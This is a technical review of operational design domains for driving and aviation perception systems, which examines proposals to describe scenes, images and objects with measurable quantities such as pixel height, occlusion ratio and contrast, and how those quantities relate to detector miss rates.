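# Image-level and object-level descriptors in the operating domains of driving perception

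## Operating-domain descriptions and what a perception system receives

An automated vehicle finds other road users with its perception system, which consists of sensors, chiefly cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), and software that picks objects out of the sensor data. No perception system works equally well everywhere, so developers describe the conditions in which they intend the vehicle to drive itself, such as on motorways but not city streets, or in light rain but not fog. Much of the later testing starts from this description, which uses terms that any driver or town council would recognise. Several research groups now propose adding quantities that an engineer can measure in the sensor data, such as the contrast of an image, the height of a pedestrian in pixels, or the share of a cyclist hidden behind a parked van.

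### The operational design domain

An operating-domain description is usually called an operational design domain, or ODD. SAE International (2021), the engineering association behind the levels of driving automation from 0 to 5, defines the ODD in its standard J3016 as the operating conditions under which a system or feature is "specifically designed to function". These include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and any traffic or road features that must be present or absent. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that drives only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. The example closest to perception is a highway feature that needs "clearly visible lane lines", but it gives no measure of visibility.

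The ODD matters most at Levels 3 and 4, where the system does all the driving inside it. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over on request, while a Level 4 system can bring the vehicle to a safe stop by itself. A Level 5 system would have no ODD limits.

The main international reference for writing down an ODD is ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023). It arranges operating conditions as a tree with three main branches. Scenery elements stay in one place: zones, junctions, bridges and tunnels, roadworks, and the drivable area with its type, geometry, lanes, signs, edges and surface. Environmental conditions cover weather, airborne particles such as fog and smoke, illumination, and data connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other traffic and the vehicle itself.

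In the tree form, admitting a higher branch also admits the predefined branches beneath it, so an ODD that allows rainfall without a stated limit also allows a cloudburst. A developer whose system copes only with light rain has to go down a level and write "below 2.5 mm/h". Conditions can also depend on one another. In ISO's example, a vehicle may travel at 70 km/h in the dry but only at 40 km/h in rain.

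Most of the environmental scales come from meteorology. Khastgir (2020), in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, the British specification that fed into the ISO standard, sets them out in full. Day means ambient light above 2,000 lux and night means less than 1 lux, with everything between them in a single "low-ambient" band whose brightest case has two thousand times the light of its darkest. Snow is heavy when a person can see less than half a kilometre through it. Khastgir is frank about the limits of such scales. Visibility rests on human sight and applies directly only to sensors that work at visible wavelengths, and the rain falling on the car at a given instant may far exceed the average that a rain gauge records. (The British text itself is no longer in force: BSI (2025) replaced it with guidance on applying the ISO standard.)

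### Conditions that exist and conditions designed for

An ODD describes the conditions a vehicle is designed to handle. ISO uses a separate term, operational domain, for the actual conditions on a road. The target operational domain is the set of conditions in the place where the vehicle will work, and the current operational domain is the set of conditions around the vehicle now. If a shuttle's ODD excludes snow but its city gets snow in January, the target domain includes conditions that the ODD does not. On a snowy morning, the current domain is outside the ODD, and the shuttle has to stop, hand over to a person or switch to a more limited mode.

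ISO is inconsistent about whether the target domain should contain the ODD or the reverse. It says first that the target domain will often be larger, then that one can expect the ODD of any system operating there to be larger, and finally that either may be larger. These remarks are easiest to reconcile if the first describes what happens in practice and the second describes what a buyer would want.

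A stricter account comes from Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*. Each attribute A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ has a set of possible values D₁, D₂, …, Dₙ. The operational domain is the set of all combinations of values:

OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

The ODD is a subset of it, defined by a finite list of statements. In Shakeri's example, the statements are that the road type is motorway, no pedestrian is present, and the speed is below 60 km/h. The notation does not limit attributes to roads and weather, so "height of the nearest pedestrian in pixels" could be an attribute just as "road type" is. Shakeri notes that the choice of attributes depends on how much detail the system's operation requires.

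Shakeri also argues that ISO 34503 misnames its contents. The tree classifies operational domains rather than ODDs, Shakeri contends, because an ODD belongs to one particular system and changes whenever engineers change its sensors. The argument has some merit for image measurements, because changing the lens changes the height in pixels of the same pedestrian on the same spot, whereas the rate of rainfall doesn't depend on the camera. A limit stated in pixels is therefore close to what an ODD is supposed to express, the capability of one vehicle. It is much less useful to a city council that wants to specify a shuttle service before choosing a shuttle.

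### From attributes to pixels

A detector, the software component that locates objects in sensor data, receives numbers for each pixel from a camera or a cloud of points from a lidar, not a description such as "night". *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two distributions. The ODD distribution is how often each condition described in human terms occurs, such as rain, roundabouts or cyclists. The sensor data distribution is how often each pattern of pixels or points occurs, which depends on the sensor as well as the ODD distribution. A camera and a lidar on the same roof therefore share one ODD distribution but have quite different data distributions. A sensor that degrades with age also shifts its data distribution, even when the conditions outside stay the same.

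A neural network learns from the data distribution, but the people who plan its tests usually think in terms of the operational design domain (ODD) distribution. A test set can therefore match the intended mix of roads and weather and still contain hardly any pedestrians who appear small, dark and partly hidden.

Abrecht and colleagues, who work at the supplier Bosch, consider it impossible to specify the inputs themselves, and simple arithmetic supports this. The number of possible colour images of 1920 by 1080 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, has about 15 million digits. They conclude that an ODD can only be a coarse description in human terms. Developers should use it to plan data collection, and should collect widely enough in the real world to capture the low-level variation that nobody specified.

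That is a serious argument against refining ODDs indefinitely, but it does not establish where to stop. In *Defining the operating environment*, guidance from the University of York, Hawkins recommends that developers begin with coarse entries and refine those that turn out to affect the vehicle, because detailed descriptions are precise but can grow too large to handle. If cameras work badly in bright, low sun, for instance, the ODD needs detail about lighting. Image and object measurements can be seen as an extension of this policy. They replace millions of pixel values with a few numbers, in the hope that these capture most of what makes a detector fail.

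For recorded data, object-level descriptors are also sometimes easier to obtain than image-level ones. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026), a study of how to design urban driving datasets, finds that most existing datasets label moving objects well but rarely record the exact environmental conditions. A researcher can get a rough estimate of past weather from the online service Open-Meteo, but the height of a labelled pedestrian in pixels comes with the label.

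### Scene, image and object

For example, on a clear, dry night, the camera of a car on an urban road takes a picture of two pedestrians. One stands 12 metres away under a street lamp. The other stands 60 metres away between lamps, in a dark coat, with one side of the body hidden by a parked van. The following descriptions cover this scene at three levels, using invented but realistic figures.

| Level | Descriptor | Pedestrian under the lamp | Pedestrian beside the van |
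|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | Road, weather, time | Urban, clear, night | Urban, clear, night |
| Image | Brightness, contrast, blur and noise of the whole frame | One set of values | The same set of values |
| Object | Distance | 12 m | 60 m |
| Object | Height in the image | 170 pixels | 34 pixels |
| Object | Occlusion ratio (share of the object's area that other objects hide) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Object | Contrast with the background | High | Close to zero |

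Scene-level attributes describe the whole driving situation, so they are the same for both pedestrians. An ODD that includes pedestrians on lit urban roads at night, with no further limit, covers both. If the detector misses the one beside the van, it has failed inside its ODD, and the recorded conditions will be the same as those for a successful detection.

An image-level descriptor is a quantity measured over a whole sensor frame. It can distinguish two frames taken seconds apart on the same road, in the same weather and at the same hour, for example if an oncoming car's headlamps wash out the second one. It still cannot distinguish the two people, since they appear in the same frame.

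Only an object-level descriptor, measured for one object in a frame, distinguishes the two pedestrians. Some of these descriptors capture the geometry of the situation, such as distance, which is the same for every camera at that position. Others describe the image, such as height in pixels, which also depends on the lens and sensor.

A test-track dataset shows how much variation one scene label can cover. *Perception Characteristics Distance* (2025) describes *SensorRainfall*, a set of 1,231 images of a red car and a dummy pedestrian on the Virginia Smart Roads, a facility that can produce artificial rain. The images cover four conditions: clear daylight, rainy daylight, rainy night, and rainy night under streetlights. The rain fell at 64 mm/h, which is "violent" on Khastgir's scale. Across the four conditions, the distance to the targets ranged from 4 to 250 metres. Apparent height is inversely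 proportional to distance, so the dummy appears about sixty times taller in the nearest view than in the farthest, a difference that a scene label does not record.

### Counting a detector's errors

Comparing descriptors requires a way to count failures. A typical camera detector outputs a list of rectangular boxes, each with a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. An evaluation program pairs these boxes with those that human annotators have already drawn around the real objects, and accepts a pair as a match if the two boxes overlap enough.

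The usual measure of overlap between a predicted box and a real one is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. It runs from 0 for boxes that do not touch to 1 for identical boxes. Suppose a pedestrian's real box is 20 pixels wide and 50 high, and the predicted box is the same size but 5 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 750 square pixels out of 1,250, an overlap of 0.6, which passes a threshold of 0.5. If the pedestrian stood twice as far away, both boxes would be half as wide and half as high, and the same 5-pixel error would reduce the overlap to one third, below the threshold. Part of any relation between object size and error therefore comes from the scoring rule rather than from image quality.

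The miss rate is the share of real objects that have no match. If a test set contains 100 pedestrians and the detector finds 80 of them, the miss rate is 20 per cent, and the recall, the share found, is 80 per cent. A detector could lower its miss rate by drawing boxes everywhere, so evaluators also look at precision, the share of its boxes that match a real object. Lowering the confidence score required to accept a box raises recall and usually reduces precision. Average precision (AP) summarises this trade-off as the precision averaged over levels of recall, at a stated overlap threshold, and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

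Miss rate is easier to use than AP for studying object-level descriptors, because every missed pedestrian has a label that gives its size and usually its distance. A false alarm corresponds to no real object, so it has no true occlusion ratio. Reporting AP for half-hidden pedestrians alone therefore requires deciding which false alarms to assign to that group.

Miss rates also show what a scene label can conceal. Write s for the scene-level attributes and d for an object's descriptors. The miss rate for a scene is an average over the objects in it:

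miss rate(s) = Σ p(d | s) × miss rate(s, d)

where p(d | s) is the share of objects in that scene type which have descriptors d, and the sum runs over all values of d. Suppose a detector misses 2 per cent of near, lit pedestrians on clear urban nights and 60 per cent of far, dark ones. A test set with nine near pedestrians for every far one gives a miss rate of 7.8 per cent. A set with equal numbers gives 31 per cent. The detector is the same in both, and so is the label "clear urban night".

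The numbers in that example are made up, and real detectors may behave less simply. If far pedestrians mostly also appear dark, counting misses by distance alone will attribute part of the effect of darkness to distance. Night may still raise the miss rate among pedestrians of equal size and contrast, in which case the scene attribute carries information that the measurements lack. Evidence is therefore needed on whether replacing or supplementing scene-level attributes with image-level and object-level descriptors improves the prediction of perception errors. That evidence would not settle whether any standards body or regulator requires developers to state these quantities or whether developers can choose.

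## Proposals for describing images and objects as well as scenes

Engineers who build perception systems have to turn an ODD into data requirements, including how many pedestrians they need, in which conditions, and how precisely labelled. Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023), in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, interviewed 19 practitioners at five companies, recruited largely through the Swedish car industry, and found that they struggle with this step. One asked what it would mean to cover child pedestrians. A team could count children by bounding-box size or by the conditions around them, and either way it would have to know whether it had enough variety as well as enough children. Another, who works on image quality, could write objective requirements for sharpness but said that their effect on a learned algorithm's performance was "not at all linear".

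When a model does badly in certain scenes, such as at night or in snow, the interviewees' teams select more samples from those conditions. But they can only select from what they have recorded, and they can't search an archive for small, dark, half-hidden pedestrians unless someone has stored those properties with the labels.

For *Setting AI in context* (2022), Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues had earlier interviewed 13 people at suppliers, car manufacturers, a research company and the Swedish Transport Administration. The interviewees complained that a phrase such as "good weather conditions" has no clear meaning, that there is no method for showing that an ODD is complete, and that the developers of the functions often have no part in defining the operating conditions. Most also considered SAE's definition incomplete, mainly because it leaves out the state of the vehicle, including what its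 sensors can do. ISO 34503 appeared after both sets of interviews, and its figures for rain and light resolve the complaint about weather fairly well but don't help with the question about children.

Both studies are small, and neither tested a solution. The remark about sharpness is also a reason to doubt that image measurements correspond directly to performance.

### Seven levels of detail

*The Machine Vision Iceberg Explained* (Padusinski, Steinhauser et al., 2024) proposes a vocabulary for what scene descriptions leave out. It sorts everything in a driving environment by scale into seven "granularity orders", with the single object at order zero.

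| Order | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| +3 | Domain | City |
| +2 | Scene | City park |
| +1 | Group of similar objects | Vegetation |
| 0 | Single object | Pedestrian |
| −1 | Side of the object that faces the sensor | Side view |
| −2 | Characteristic part | Hand |
| −3 | Surface detail | Print on a T-shirt |

ISO's tree separates conditions by kind, while the granularity orders let a tester link a pedestrian to the print on their shirt and to the park behind them.

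The case for image-level and object-level descriptors rests on a criticism of scenario-based testing, in which testers run the same manoeuvre many times at different speeds and distances. In the camera image, these changes mostly move and rescale the same objects. A detector might find people in front of buildings but miss them in front of parkland, and tests that never change the background will not reveal this. The criticism fairly describes common practice, though testers could vary the background too.

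To decide which links matter, Padusinski and colleagues defined seven general failures by analogy with human disorders of visual recognition. They include failing to pick one person out of a crowd, failing to recognise a person from the side, and detecting an arm without inferring that a person is present. Testers then put each result into one of four classes (recognised, misclassified, unrecognised, or a phantom with no real object) and connect it in a graph to the object, its parts and its surroundings. If failures repeatedly share a connection, testers treat it as a possible cause.

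The group tried this by hand on three scenarios, using three pretrained models. One test was meant to check whether the system recognised a person crossing the road. It kept failing because the model classified a 30 km/h sign painted on the road as a car, which made the vehicle stop. This cause would not have appeared in a log of speeds and distances. In another scenario, a lidar model trained on Karlsruhe streets, lined mostly with trees and buildings, labelled a road through a flat meadow as vegetation from five metres onwards.

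These cases show that surroundings and surface details can matter, but three scenarios give no error rates, and the group did not compare the orders with ordinary scene attributes as predictors. The orders are also only names, so pedestrians 34 and 170 pixels high are both order 0, and a tester has to attach the size separately. Padusinski and colleagues accept that manual labelling cannot keep up with terabytes of recordings and that the method needs automation to be useful.

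### From a landing cone to a runway in pixels

Aviation researchers have gone further in describing images quantitatively. In *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) set out to build training and test data for a camera system that finds the runway while an aircraft lands. Their dataset, LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), combines synthetic images with frames from real landing videos. They followed a draft aviation standard, ED-324/ARP6983, under which developers first write an ODD for the whole system and then restate it as a machine-learning constituent ODD, which covers the learned component and its inputs.

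The system's ODD starts as a "generic landing approach cone" with six parameters. Three give the aircraft's position relative to the runway, and three give its orientation.

| Parameter | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Along-track distance | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (about 150 m to 5.6 km) |
| Vertical path angle | −3.8° to −2.2° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
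| Roll | −10° to 10° |

Cappi and colleagues then narrowed the domain. The runway must have the standard pattern of painted stripes at its start, the aircraft must be inside the cone of only one runway, and that runway must be fully visible. For a detector, this ODD is the infinite set of images that a camera could record during such landings. They point out that nobody can check a dataset against this definition.

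The proposal first uses a standard projection to compute the pixel coordinates of the runway's four corners from the aircraft's position and orientation and the camera's focal length. This converts ranges on six flight parameters into ranges on the runway's position, size and shape in the image, which are object-level descriptors.

Next, experts list what a person uses to recognise a runway. The primary concepts include its four-sided outline, a clear edge against the surroundings and the main markings. A control tower helps but is not necessary, and the colour of the nearby fields should make no difference. The experts also list things that rule a runway out, such as the cars and central divider of a motorway. The lists depend on distance, because the markings that distinguish a runway from a motorway at 300 metres may be invisible at five kilometres.

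If a system's ODD includes weather conditions such as mist and bright sunshine, developers have to restate them as, for example, ranges of contrast and brightness. They also have to justify the translation and say how often each value should occur, which can differ between airports such as Toulouse and Montreal.

Cappi and colleagues did not carry out this step, which is the most interesting one for driving. They give no ranges for contrast or brightness. They generated their synthetic images with Google Earth Studio, which could not simulate bad weather or realistic night scenes, so they restricted the landing system's ODD to clear daylight. They have since connected the generator to Microsoft Flight Simulator, which can vary the weather, but their checks cover only the clear-daylight version.

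### What the runway checks established

The draft standard also asks for data quality requirements, and Cappi and colleagues used four:

- Source suitability: the images come from a source that fits the purpose, so synthetic images have to resemble what a real camera would record.
- Completeness: the data cover the operating conditions and scenarios in the ODD.
- Representativeness: each parameter covers its full range, in the specified proportions.
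- Accuracy: the labels match reality.

A plot of aircraft positions, made to assess completeness, showed that the training images fill the whole cone. The airports come from all over the world. Accuracy was easy to achieve for the synthetic images because the generator calculates the corner positions.

Assessing representativeness took more work. In both the training and test data, most runway centres lie near the middle of the image and almost none near the top or bottom, because pitch is limited and users have to crop away a watermark. In the real frames, runways tend to appear towards the bottom right, apparently because of the cameras' position in the cockpit. The areas of the runway boxes follow similar distributions in the training and test data. Nearly all the boxes exceed 25 by 25 pixels, which the group considers large enough for a person to find the runway, but very large boxes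 are scarce, so a detector would get few examples from close to the ground.

Distance was harder to compare because the real videos record only the time left until landing. The group assumed that aircraft land at similar speeds, so they used time as a stand-in for distance and compared only the shapes of the two distributions.

These checks could catch a sampling mistake, but Cappi and colleagues assume that the test set represents the ODD faithfully and compare the training set with it. One generator made most of both sets, so they are likely to agree. The group leaves the most important requirement here, that the synthetic images match real ones, to future work. They also report no results from a detector, so their study offers no evidence that data meeting these requirements lead to fewer errors.

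The ODD also has an internal conflict. It requires the whole runway to be in view of the aircraft's nose camera, but Cappi and colleagues measure distance to the aiming point, which lies 300 metres past the start of the runway. If the ODD is taken literally, an aircraft at the near end of the cone has already crossed the start of the runway, so the whole runway cannot be in the camera's view. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), the next version of the dataset, avoids the problem by measuring from the start of the runway and stopping 280 metres short of it.

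They also criticise the original cone for producing unrealistic landings, and note that airports with two or more runways, which the first version left out, handle 80 per cent of commercial air traffic. The new dataset has about 110,000 images from five virtual globes and flight simulators, still in clear weather. The same coordinates put a runway in slightly different places in different tools, so an aircraft near the edge of the cone can be inside the ODD in one tool and outside it in another. Bougacha and colleagues therefore add a tolerance band around the cone. A carmaker that set a limit in pixels would probably need a tolerance band too, since mounting and calibration vary slightly between cameras.

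### Drones, pedestrians and road markings

The fullest set of published image limits comes from a system that watches the sky. Belcaid, Bonnafous and colleagues (2024), in *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions*, developed a ground station whose camera confirms whether an object picked up by radar is an intruding drone. Experts supplied scenarios, from which the group derived system-level limits: drones between 0.5 and 1 metre across, between 6 am and 10 pm, under skies from sunny to slightly cloudy. The group then wrote a second list for the images:

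- Each object occupies 20 to 400 square pixels, and 95 per cent of objects occupy no more than 100.
- Objects are equally likely to appear anywhere in the frame.
- The mean brightness of the frame lies within a set range.
- The main patterns in the frame repeat over more than 20 pixels, which admits backgrounds from clear sky to complex grass.

A program can check every item on this list. The group checked object positions and found that 70 per cent of the drones in its original data were in a narrow patch at the centre of the frame. A detector trained on these images might have learned to detect drones only there. The group surrounded each picture with background images and cut out random windows, which spread the drones evenly across the frame. Together with other alterations, such as changes in brightness, this more than tripled the size of the dataset. The cropping added no new drones,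 so a dataset can satisfy a limit on position and still lack variety.

The check on size is less convincing. Belcaid and colleagues report that almost 95 per cent of the boxes are smaller than 100 by 100 pixels and conclude that the data comply. But a 100 by 100 box covers 10,000 square pixels, a hundred times the 100 stated in the list. The figures are consistent only if "square pixels" in the list means the side length of a square box.

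*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla et al., 2023) supplies some of the theory behind these aviation cases. It describes an ODD by three groups of parameters: the environment, the operation of the aircraft, and the health of the system. It lists brightness, contrast and blur under environment. Placing blur there is a little odd, because blur can also come from a dirty or badly focused lens, which belongs under health.

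Kaakai and colleagues' most useful idea here is a category they call novelty. Novelty data lie inside the ODD by its stated parameters but would lie outside it if developers had included one more parameter. The pedestrian beside the parked van in the earlier night scene could be an example. The category explains why a missing descriptor matters, but not how to identify it. Kaakai and colleagues illustrate it with altitude and airspeed, not images. In their example, engineers limit take-off speed to Mach 0.4 and then discover that heavy cargo aircraft often exceed it.

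Work on pedestrians has concentrated on organising expert knowledge. In *Using ontologies for dataset engineering in automotive AI applications*, Herrmann, Witt and colleagues built an ontology, a machine-readable map of concepts and their relations, that includes features particularly important to neural networks. *One Ontology To Rule Them All* (2022), a later proposal in the same field, reports that this ontology consists of 22 smaller ones and covers pedestrians hidden by other objects. Herrmann's group used it to create a synthetic test set for a case resembling those of Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars. Synthetic images are practical here because whoever generates the scene already knows where every object is and what hides it. The synthetic dataset *SynPeDS* (2022) also includes a lot of extra information about its urban scenes, to support safety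 analysis of pedestrian detection.

The latest extension of ISO 34503 adds detail mostly at the level of the scene. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) expanded part of the ISO list to 232 concepts to test whether vision-language models can recognise them. The concepts include 55 kinds of road marking and 42 "trigger conditions", such as reduced legibility of a sign. Legibility depends on contrast, size and dirt, but the group did not measure these. It chose ten pictures for each concept and assigned each picture to the concept that dominated it. It also left out vehicles and pedestrians, reasoning that specialised detectors already handle them well.

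| Proposal | Levels covered | How values arise | Who sets the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padusinski and colleagues | Parts of objects up to whole domains | People judge and label them | Nobody; the scheme sorts test results |
| Cappi and colleagues | Scene and object; image in outline | Calculated from flight geometry and labels | Landing standards and experts, then the image generator |
| Belcaid and colleagues | Scene, image and object | Calculated from images and labels | Experts for the scene, developers for the image |
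| Kaakai and colleagues | Scene and image, plus the system's health | Measured, in principle | Engineers, from the aircraft's mission |
| Herrmann and colleagues | Scene and object | Chosen when generating the image | Perception experts |
| Ünal and colleagues | Scene, with some judgements of visibility | People judge them | Nobody; the list has categories only |

The numerical limits for runways and drones come from mission requirements, geometry and technical choices. Neither group reports setting them by increasing the distance or lowering the contrast until a detector began to fail. The limit for runway size uses a human observer as its reference. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), who also work on runway detection, note in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that the limits of a system's ODD do not always match the limits that matter in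 the data. A dataset can therefore comply with its image-level ODD even though the detector fails well inside it.

Limits on occlusion are also harder to apply to cars than to aircraft. A crew can abandon a landing if the runway disappears from view, but a car cannot prevent a pedestrian from stepping out from behind a van, so an ODD that excluded occlusion ratios above 0.5 would exclude most city streets. Such a limit would have to work indirectly, for example by lowering the permitted speed beside parked vehicles. Otherwise it can only specify what the test data must contain.

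### The growth in combinations

The main objection to all these proposals is that every added descriptor multiplies the number of cases to cover. The practitioners Heyn and colleagues interviewed already considered it impossible to list every scenario in an ODD. Even Padusinski and colleagues, who want more detail, call the number of factors a major challenge.

Arithmetic supports the objection. An ODD with 6 road types, 4 kinds of weather and 3 levels of daylight has 72 combinations. Describing each pedestrian by 5 bands of height in pixels, 4 of occlusion, 4 of contrast and 3 of blur raises the number to 72 × 240 = 17,280. A test set with 100 pedestrians for each combination would need more than 1.7 million pedestrians, even if every combination were equally common. If a combination accounts for one pedestrian in a million, finding 100 examples of it would require a random sample of about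 100 million pedestrians.

Cappi and colleagues reply that developers can reduce the number of parameters by looking for ones that depend on one another. Belcaid and colleagues give the example of combining the position of the sun and the presence of clouds into a single attribute, lighting.

Some descriptors can be merged with little loss. A child 1 metre tall at 20 metres and an adult 1.75 metres tall at 35 metres have the same height in pixels, so perhaps 5 bands of pixel height can replace the 15 combinations of 3 stature bands and 5 distance bands. In fog, however, the adult will have lower contrast because there are 15 more metres of fog between the adult and the camera. The merger is safe only if the remaining descriptors, here pixel height and contrast, capture every effect of distance and stature on the detector.

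The lighting example does not meet that condition. A low sun can dazzle the camera from the front but lights the scene well from behind the camera. Both cases count as "sunny", so the merged attribute omits a difference that could determine whether the detector fails. An image-level measure of glare would be needed to record that difference.

Developers also risk losing information if they merge two descriptors merely because they vary together in the data. If most distant pedestrians in a dataset are also dark, a single "distant and dark" scale would describe the dataset well, but it could not represent somebody in black clothing ten metres from the car. Unlike the link between distance and pixel height, which follows from physics, the link between distance and darkness may disappear when the fleet moves to a city with different street lamps.

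Removing combinations that make no sense also shortens the list. *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, Rabe's plan for a doctoral thesis, proposes doing this with logical rules, one of which would remove cars that cross a motorway. Each remaining scenario would need a minimum number of data points. *LARD 2.0* similarly narrows the permitted roll from 30 degrees to 10 as the aircraft approaches, which removes steeply banked aircraft close to the ground. Such rules are safer for aircraft on a prescribed approach than for traffic. Pedestrians do sometimes walk on motorways, and a rule that excluded them would delete a case that a safety engineer would want to keep.

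Developers can also choose not to cover every combination. The runway checks cover one descriptor at a time, which in the driving example means filling 29 bands instead of 17,280 combinations. But if half of 1,000 pedestrians are small and half have low contrast, the dataset may contain 500 who are both, or none, and the separate counts will be the same either way. A compromise is to cover every pair of bands from different descriptors. This example has 357 such pairs, and each pedestrian fills 21 of them. Covering pairs would still miss a failure that needs three conditions together, such as a pedestrian who is far away, dark and half hidden.

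Measured quantities have one advantage over names, which is that an engineer can estimate results for values that were not tested. Miss rates in rain and fog do not give the miss rate in snow, but results for objects 30 and 50 pixels high help estimate the result at 40, and a fitted curve can replace many separate counts. How much data this saves depends on the shape of the curve. If detection performance drops sharply below a certain size, the engineer needs many examples around that size, and will not know what it is before testing the detector.

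## Defining the descriptors and deriving them from weather, geometry and optics

A curve that relates miss rate to size or contrast only helps if everyone measures size and contrast the same way. This is nearly true for size in pixels, but contrast has at least three common formulas, and occlusion classes differ between driving datasets.

### Size in pixels

In the simplest model of a camera, the pinhole model, light travels from the object in straight lines through a single point and forms an image on the sensor behind it. The object and its image form two triangles of the same shape, so

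h = f × H ÷ d

where h is the object's height in the image in pixels, H is its real height, d is its distance and f is the focal length in pixels. To find f, an engineer divides the focal length of the lens by the width of one pixel. Dollár, Wojek and colleagues, in *Pedestrian Detection*, described the Caltech Pedestrian Dataset, which they filmed from a car in Los Angeles. Their lens had a focal length of 7.5 mm and their pixels were 7.5 micrometres wide, so f was about 1,000. The two pedestrians in the earlier night scene, 170 and 34 pixels tall at 12 and 60 metres, fit a person of 1.7 metres and a focal length of 1,200 pixels.

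Calculating an object's distance from the height of its labelled box requires the focal length f and a guess at the object's real height H. *Occlusion for Free* (Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues, 2026) does this for KITTI, a German driving dataset, by assuming that people are 1.83 metres tall, which places children farther away than they are.

Dollár and colleagues measured pedestrians by height rather than width because width changes with stride and arm position. They called pedestrians near if they were at least 80 pixels tall, far if they were 30 pixels or less, and medium in between. They based these limits partly on driving time. At 55 km/h, a car is 1.5 seconds from a 1.8-metre pedestrian who appears 80 pixels tall and 4 seconds from one who appears 30 pixels tall. At twice that speed, a pedestrian 4 seconds away is only about 15 pixels tall, so a size limit based on stopping time depends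 on the speed of the road as well as the camera.

The word "small" has a less settled definition. *The Adaptability and Challenges of Autonomous Vehicles to Pedestrians in Urban China* (2020) lists several, including one from COCO, a general image dataset whose small objects cover an area of less than 32 by 32 pixels. A pedestrian 45 pixels tall and 18 wide is small by COCO's definition but medium in the Caltech dataset. The same pedestrian is tall enough for the easiest of KITTI's three difficulty levels, which starts at 40 pixels according to the benchmark's web page, cvlibs' *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*.

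### Hidden and cut-off parts

The occlusion ratio also has a simple formula:

occlusion ratio = 1 − visible area ÷ full area

The full area of a partly hidden person is hard to measure because a photograph doesn't show the hidden part. Dollár and colleagues had annotators draw one box around the visible part and another around their estimate of the whole person. For CityPersons, another pedestrian dataset, annotators drew a line from the head to the feet, guessing either end if necessary, and a program added a box whose width was 0.41 times its height. Onyenweaku and colleagues avoided guessing by rendering scenes from the driving simulator CARLA a second time without the objects in front, which gives the full area exactly.

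An occlusion ratio computed from boxes can differ from one computed from pixels. Suppose a lamp post hides a vertical strip down the middle of a pedestrian, a fifth of the body. The visible part still extends from one shoulder to the other, so its box is identical to the full-body box and the ratio is 0. A pixel mask, which marks the pixels that belong to the person, would give 0.2. Dollár and colleagues recorded 0 whenever a box could not represent the visible region, for example when the pedestrian was behind a diagonal object.

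*An Objective Method for Pedestrian Occlusion Level Classification* (Gilroy, Glavin and colleagues, 2022) uses pixel masks to check a third method. A neural network looks for 17 points on the body, such as elbows and knees, and a program adds up fixed percentages for the visible parts: 9 for the head, 18 for each half of the torso, 4.5 for each half of an arm and 9 for each half of a leg, which total 99. A pedestrian whose lower legs are behind a kerbside planter is therefore about 18 per cent occluded. This method matched the pixel masks better than the CityPersons method did on 200 images with obstacles pasted over the pedestrians. It also counts self-occlusion, such as an arm hidden behind the person's own body, so a pedestrian with nothing in front of them can have a ratio above zero. The definition used for ODDs would give zero because it counts only what other objects hide.

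The direction of an occlusion scale needs checking. The formula that Gilroy and colleagues print for the pixel-wise occlusion ratio divides the visible area by the full area, so it gives the visible share rather than the occluded share.

Most datasets don't publish a ratio at all, only a class.

| Dataset | Basis of the label | Classes, by share hidden | Class of a pedestrian who is half hidden |
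|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech | Visible and full boxes | Partial 1–35%, heavy 35–80% | Heavy |
| CityPersons | Visible box and a full box of fixed proportions | Reasonable up to 35%, heavy from 35% | Heavy |
| EuroCity Persons | Annotator's estimate | Low 10–40%, moderate 40–80%, strong above 80% | Moderate |
| NREC (people on farmland) | Visible share of the person | Clear below 30%, partial 30–70%, heavy above 70% | Partial |
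| KITTI | Annotator's judgement | Fully visible, partly occluded, largely occluded, unknown | Depends on the annotator |

The table omits the upper limit for CityPersons because sources differ on it. Gilroy and colleagues give 75 per cent hidden, while *SSA-CNN* (2019), which reports detector tests on the dataset, gives a minimum of 20 per cent visible, or 80 per cent hidden. The NREC limits come from *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (2017).

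KITTI's labels lose the most information. Its file format, described in NVIDIA's *Data Input for Object Detection*, records occlusion as a whole number from 0 to 3, where 3 means unknown. These levels cannot be converted back into a ratio. Onyenweaku and colleagues count levels 2 and 3 together as heavy occlusion, so their heavy class can include people whose occlusion the annotator could not determine.

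A ratio also leaves out which part is hidden. In the Caltech data, the feet are usually hidden and the head is usually visible, presumably because most obstacles stand on the ground. Dollár and colleagues sorted the occlusions into 126 possible patterns, and seven of these accounted for nearly 97 per cent of cases. A ratio of 0.5 in ordinary traffic therefore nearly always means that the legs or one side are hidden, so a test set that hides heads at the same ratio does not test the same detection problem.

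Truncation is the share of an object that lies outside the frame. KITTI stores it as a separate fraction, whereas NREC counts the edge of the image as another source of occlusion. Separate values are more useful to an engineer, because a wider lens can reduce truncation but not occlusion by a parked van. KITTI's difficulty levels combine truncation, occlusion and size. The easy level requires a height of at least 40 pixels, full visibility and no more than 15 per cent truncation, so a detector's lower score on a harder level could be due to any of the three.

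### Contrast

Luminance is the amount of light that a surface sends towards the camera, in candelas per square metre. The three usual measures of contrast are:

Weber contrast = (target luminance − background luminance) ÷ background luminance

Michelson contrast = (highest luminance − lowest luminance) ÷ (highest + lowest)

Root-mean-square contrast = standard deviation of luminance ÷ mean luminance

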